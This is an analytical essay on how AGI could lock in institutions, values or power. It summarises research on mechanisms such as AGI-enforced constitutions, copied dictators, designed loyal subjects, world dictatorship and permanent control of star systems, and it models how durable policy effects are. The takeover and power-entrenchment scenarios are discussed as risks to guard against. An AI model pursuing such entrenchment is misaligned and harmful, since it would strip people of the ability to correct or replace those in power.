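*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions based on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could avoid the past causes of instability, such as foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. If they could, the fact that rulers, laws and values have always changed would be weaker evidence that whatever people establish now will change too. The paper defines a feature of society as becoming locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply.

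Earlier arguments for lock-in had been thin. Holden Karnofsky, who used the idea to argue that this could be the most important century in history, admitted on his blog, Cold Takes, that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". He had linked to informal notes by Riedel but had no in-depth technical report to draw on.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events this century could have lasting effects. He estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that they will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. He describes seven mechanisms that could make effects last. Four would give people more control over the future, and three would reduce disruption.

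The first mechanism is an institution run by AGI. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it command of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. If later versions seemed to drift from the original, officials could reload the original and use it to check them. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it.

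Copying prevents one kind of value drift, since the original stays unchanged. But the original would have to rule on technologies and kinds of minds that its designers never imagined, and its rulings might horrify them. The institution would then persist without carrying out their intentions. It might also lose to a rival that was free to adapt.

The second mechanism is immortality. Forethought gives the example of Stalin copying his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. This would remove the problem of succession, but Stalin trusted nobody, so his copies might not trust one another, and long-lived rulers might also change their minds.

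Third, people could design their successors. Most new minds after AGI would probably be AI systems whose preferences someone had chosen, and parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects had been designed to be loyal would not need to watch them. Even a free society might entrench its current moral views by giving them to every new mind. This mechanism is weaker if many designers with different values compete, because the designs that spread fastest may not be ones anybody wanted to last.

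Strong self-modification, the fourth mechanism, would let people make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot could choose to be certain of a religion forever, and to want to keep that certainty. MacAskill says this is a long-term worry only if such people hold power for a very long time. Someone who cannot learn from evidence might lose power to someone who can, although a zealot could avoid much of this disadvantage by making only their values permanent and leaving their factual beliefs open to revision.

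Extreme technological progress might remove several sources of disruption. Forethought argues that once society has discovered nearly everything it can, no new invention will upset the balance of power, and superintelligent planners will prevent most disasters and mistakes. But nobody knows how long that would take, and until then rapid discovery would disrupt society more than usual. A present-day AI policy would therefore lack this protection during the years when its effects were most likely to be undone.

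The sixth mechanism is a global concentration of power, which would end competition between states. MacAskill thinks a world dictator would be more likely to entrench themselves than to reflect or step down, partly because dictators tend to be narcissistic or cruel and would not have to listen to critics. Past empires often broke up through internal rivalry, but loyal AI forces could make that harder.

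The seventh is defence-dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but Forethought suggests that star systems might be permanently defensible, so the first groups to claim them could keep them indefinitely. The first claims might come soon after an intelligence explosion, because launching small probes to every star system in the galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. The argument depends on what weapons that nobody has invented yet could do, and a single effective method of attack would undermine it.

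### Later actors with more power

These mechanisms preserve whatever the most powerful actors want when the technology arrives, and those actors may first cancel what a campaign achieved years earlier. For example, a world government with AGI could drop a testing rule from 2026.

Forethought answers that a short period of power can lead to a longer one. Leaders who are secure for 10 years can use that time to become secure for the next 20, then use those 20 years to become secure for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In the decay model, this means that r falls over time.

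Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each period, the first period is a decade, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. After seven periods, or 1,270 years, they have a 48% chance of still being in power. With a constant 10% risk per decade, the chance would be less than two in a million. But if every period carries a 10% risk, the chance still approaches zero eventually. If the risk also halves with each period, the leaders have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Permanent lock-in therefore requires the risk per period to keep shrinking fast enough. MacAskill's argument makes this conceivable but doesn't show how likely it is.

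His best example of an early effect that might qualify is the American Constitution. The framers' liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years, and could last much longer if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds those values into its institutions. But the Constitution is one famous survivor, and many others from that period disappeared within a few years. The example also shows that a policy can have a lasting effect only if people keep supporting it until the technology for lock-in arrives.

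### Which aims need to last

If decisive events are near, the effects of some efforts need to last only until those events happen. The table shows the share of an effect that remains under three assumed rates of loss.

| Yearly chance of loss | After 3 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, perhaps a company's promise | 51% | 1% |
| 5%, perhaps a rule others would soon have adopted | 86% | 36% |
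| 1%, perhaps an ordinary law | 97% | 82% |

Some efforts need to last only until they have influenced a decision or event that is hard to reverse. A company's promise to let outsiders test its models can be worth winning if the most dangerous models are three years away, but is worth little if they are 20 years away. The same is true of placing a well-informed person to advise a minister, or preventing the theft of a particular model. A trial of an inspection method can also be short, because negotiators can use the published result whenever talks begin.

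Other aims fail if the effect is temporary. A pact to hold back superintelligence has to last until people know how to make it safe. AI 2040 gives its agreement a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, which is equivalent to about 6.3% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the agreement would have a 27% chance of remaining intact for 20 years. Safeguards against a small group seizing power also have to last, since the group needs only one gap in them.

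Protection against a recurring danger falls between these cases. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of catastrophe in each of five years, which gives it a 59% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. A measure that halves the risk for one year raises that chance to 62%, while one that halves the risk in all five years raises it to 77%. The temporary measure helps, but a planner should not value it as if it had ended the danger.

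If the decisive period comes later than expected, short-lived gains may be lost before it begins, and someone will have to win them again. Making every rule hard to change would avoid this, but it would also preserve mistakes and close off options. A legislature can reduce this problem by making an institution permanent and its technical rules easy to change. For example, it could establish an AI inspectorate by law, guarantee its funding and right of access, and require the inspectorate to revise the computing-power threshold for inspections every year.
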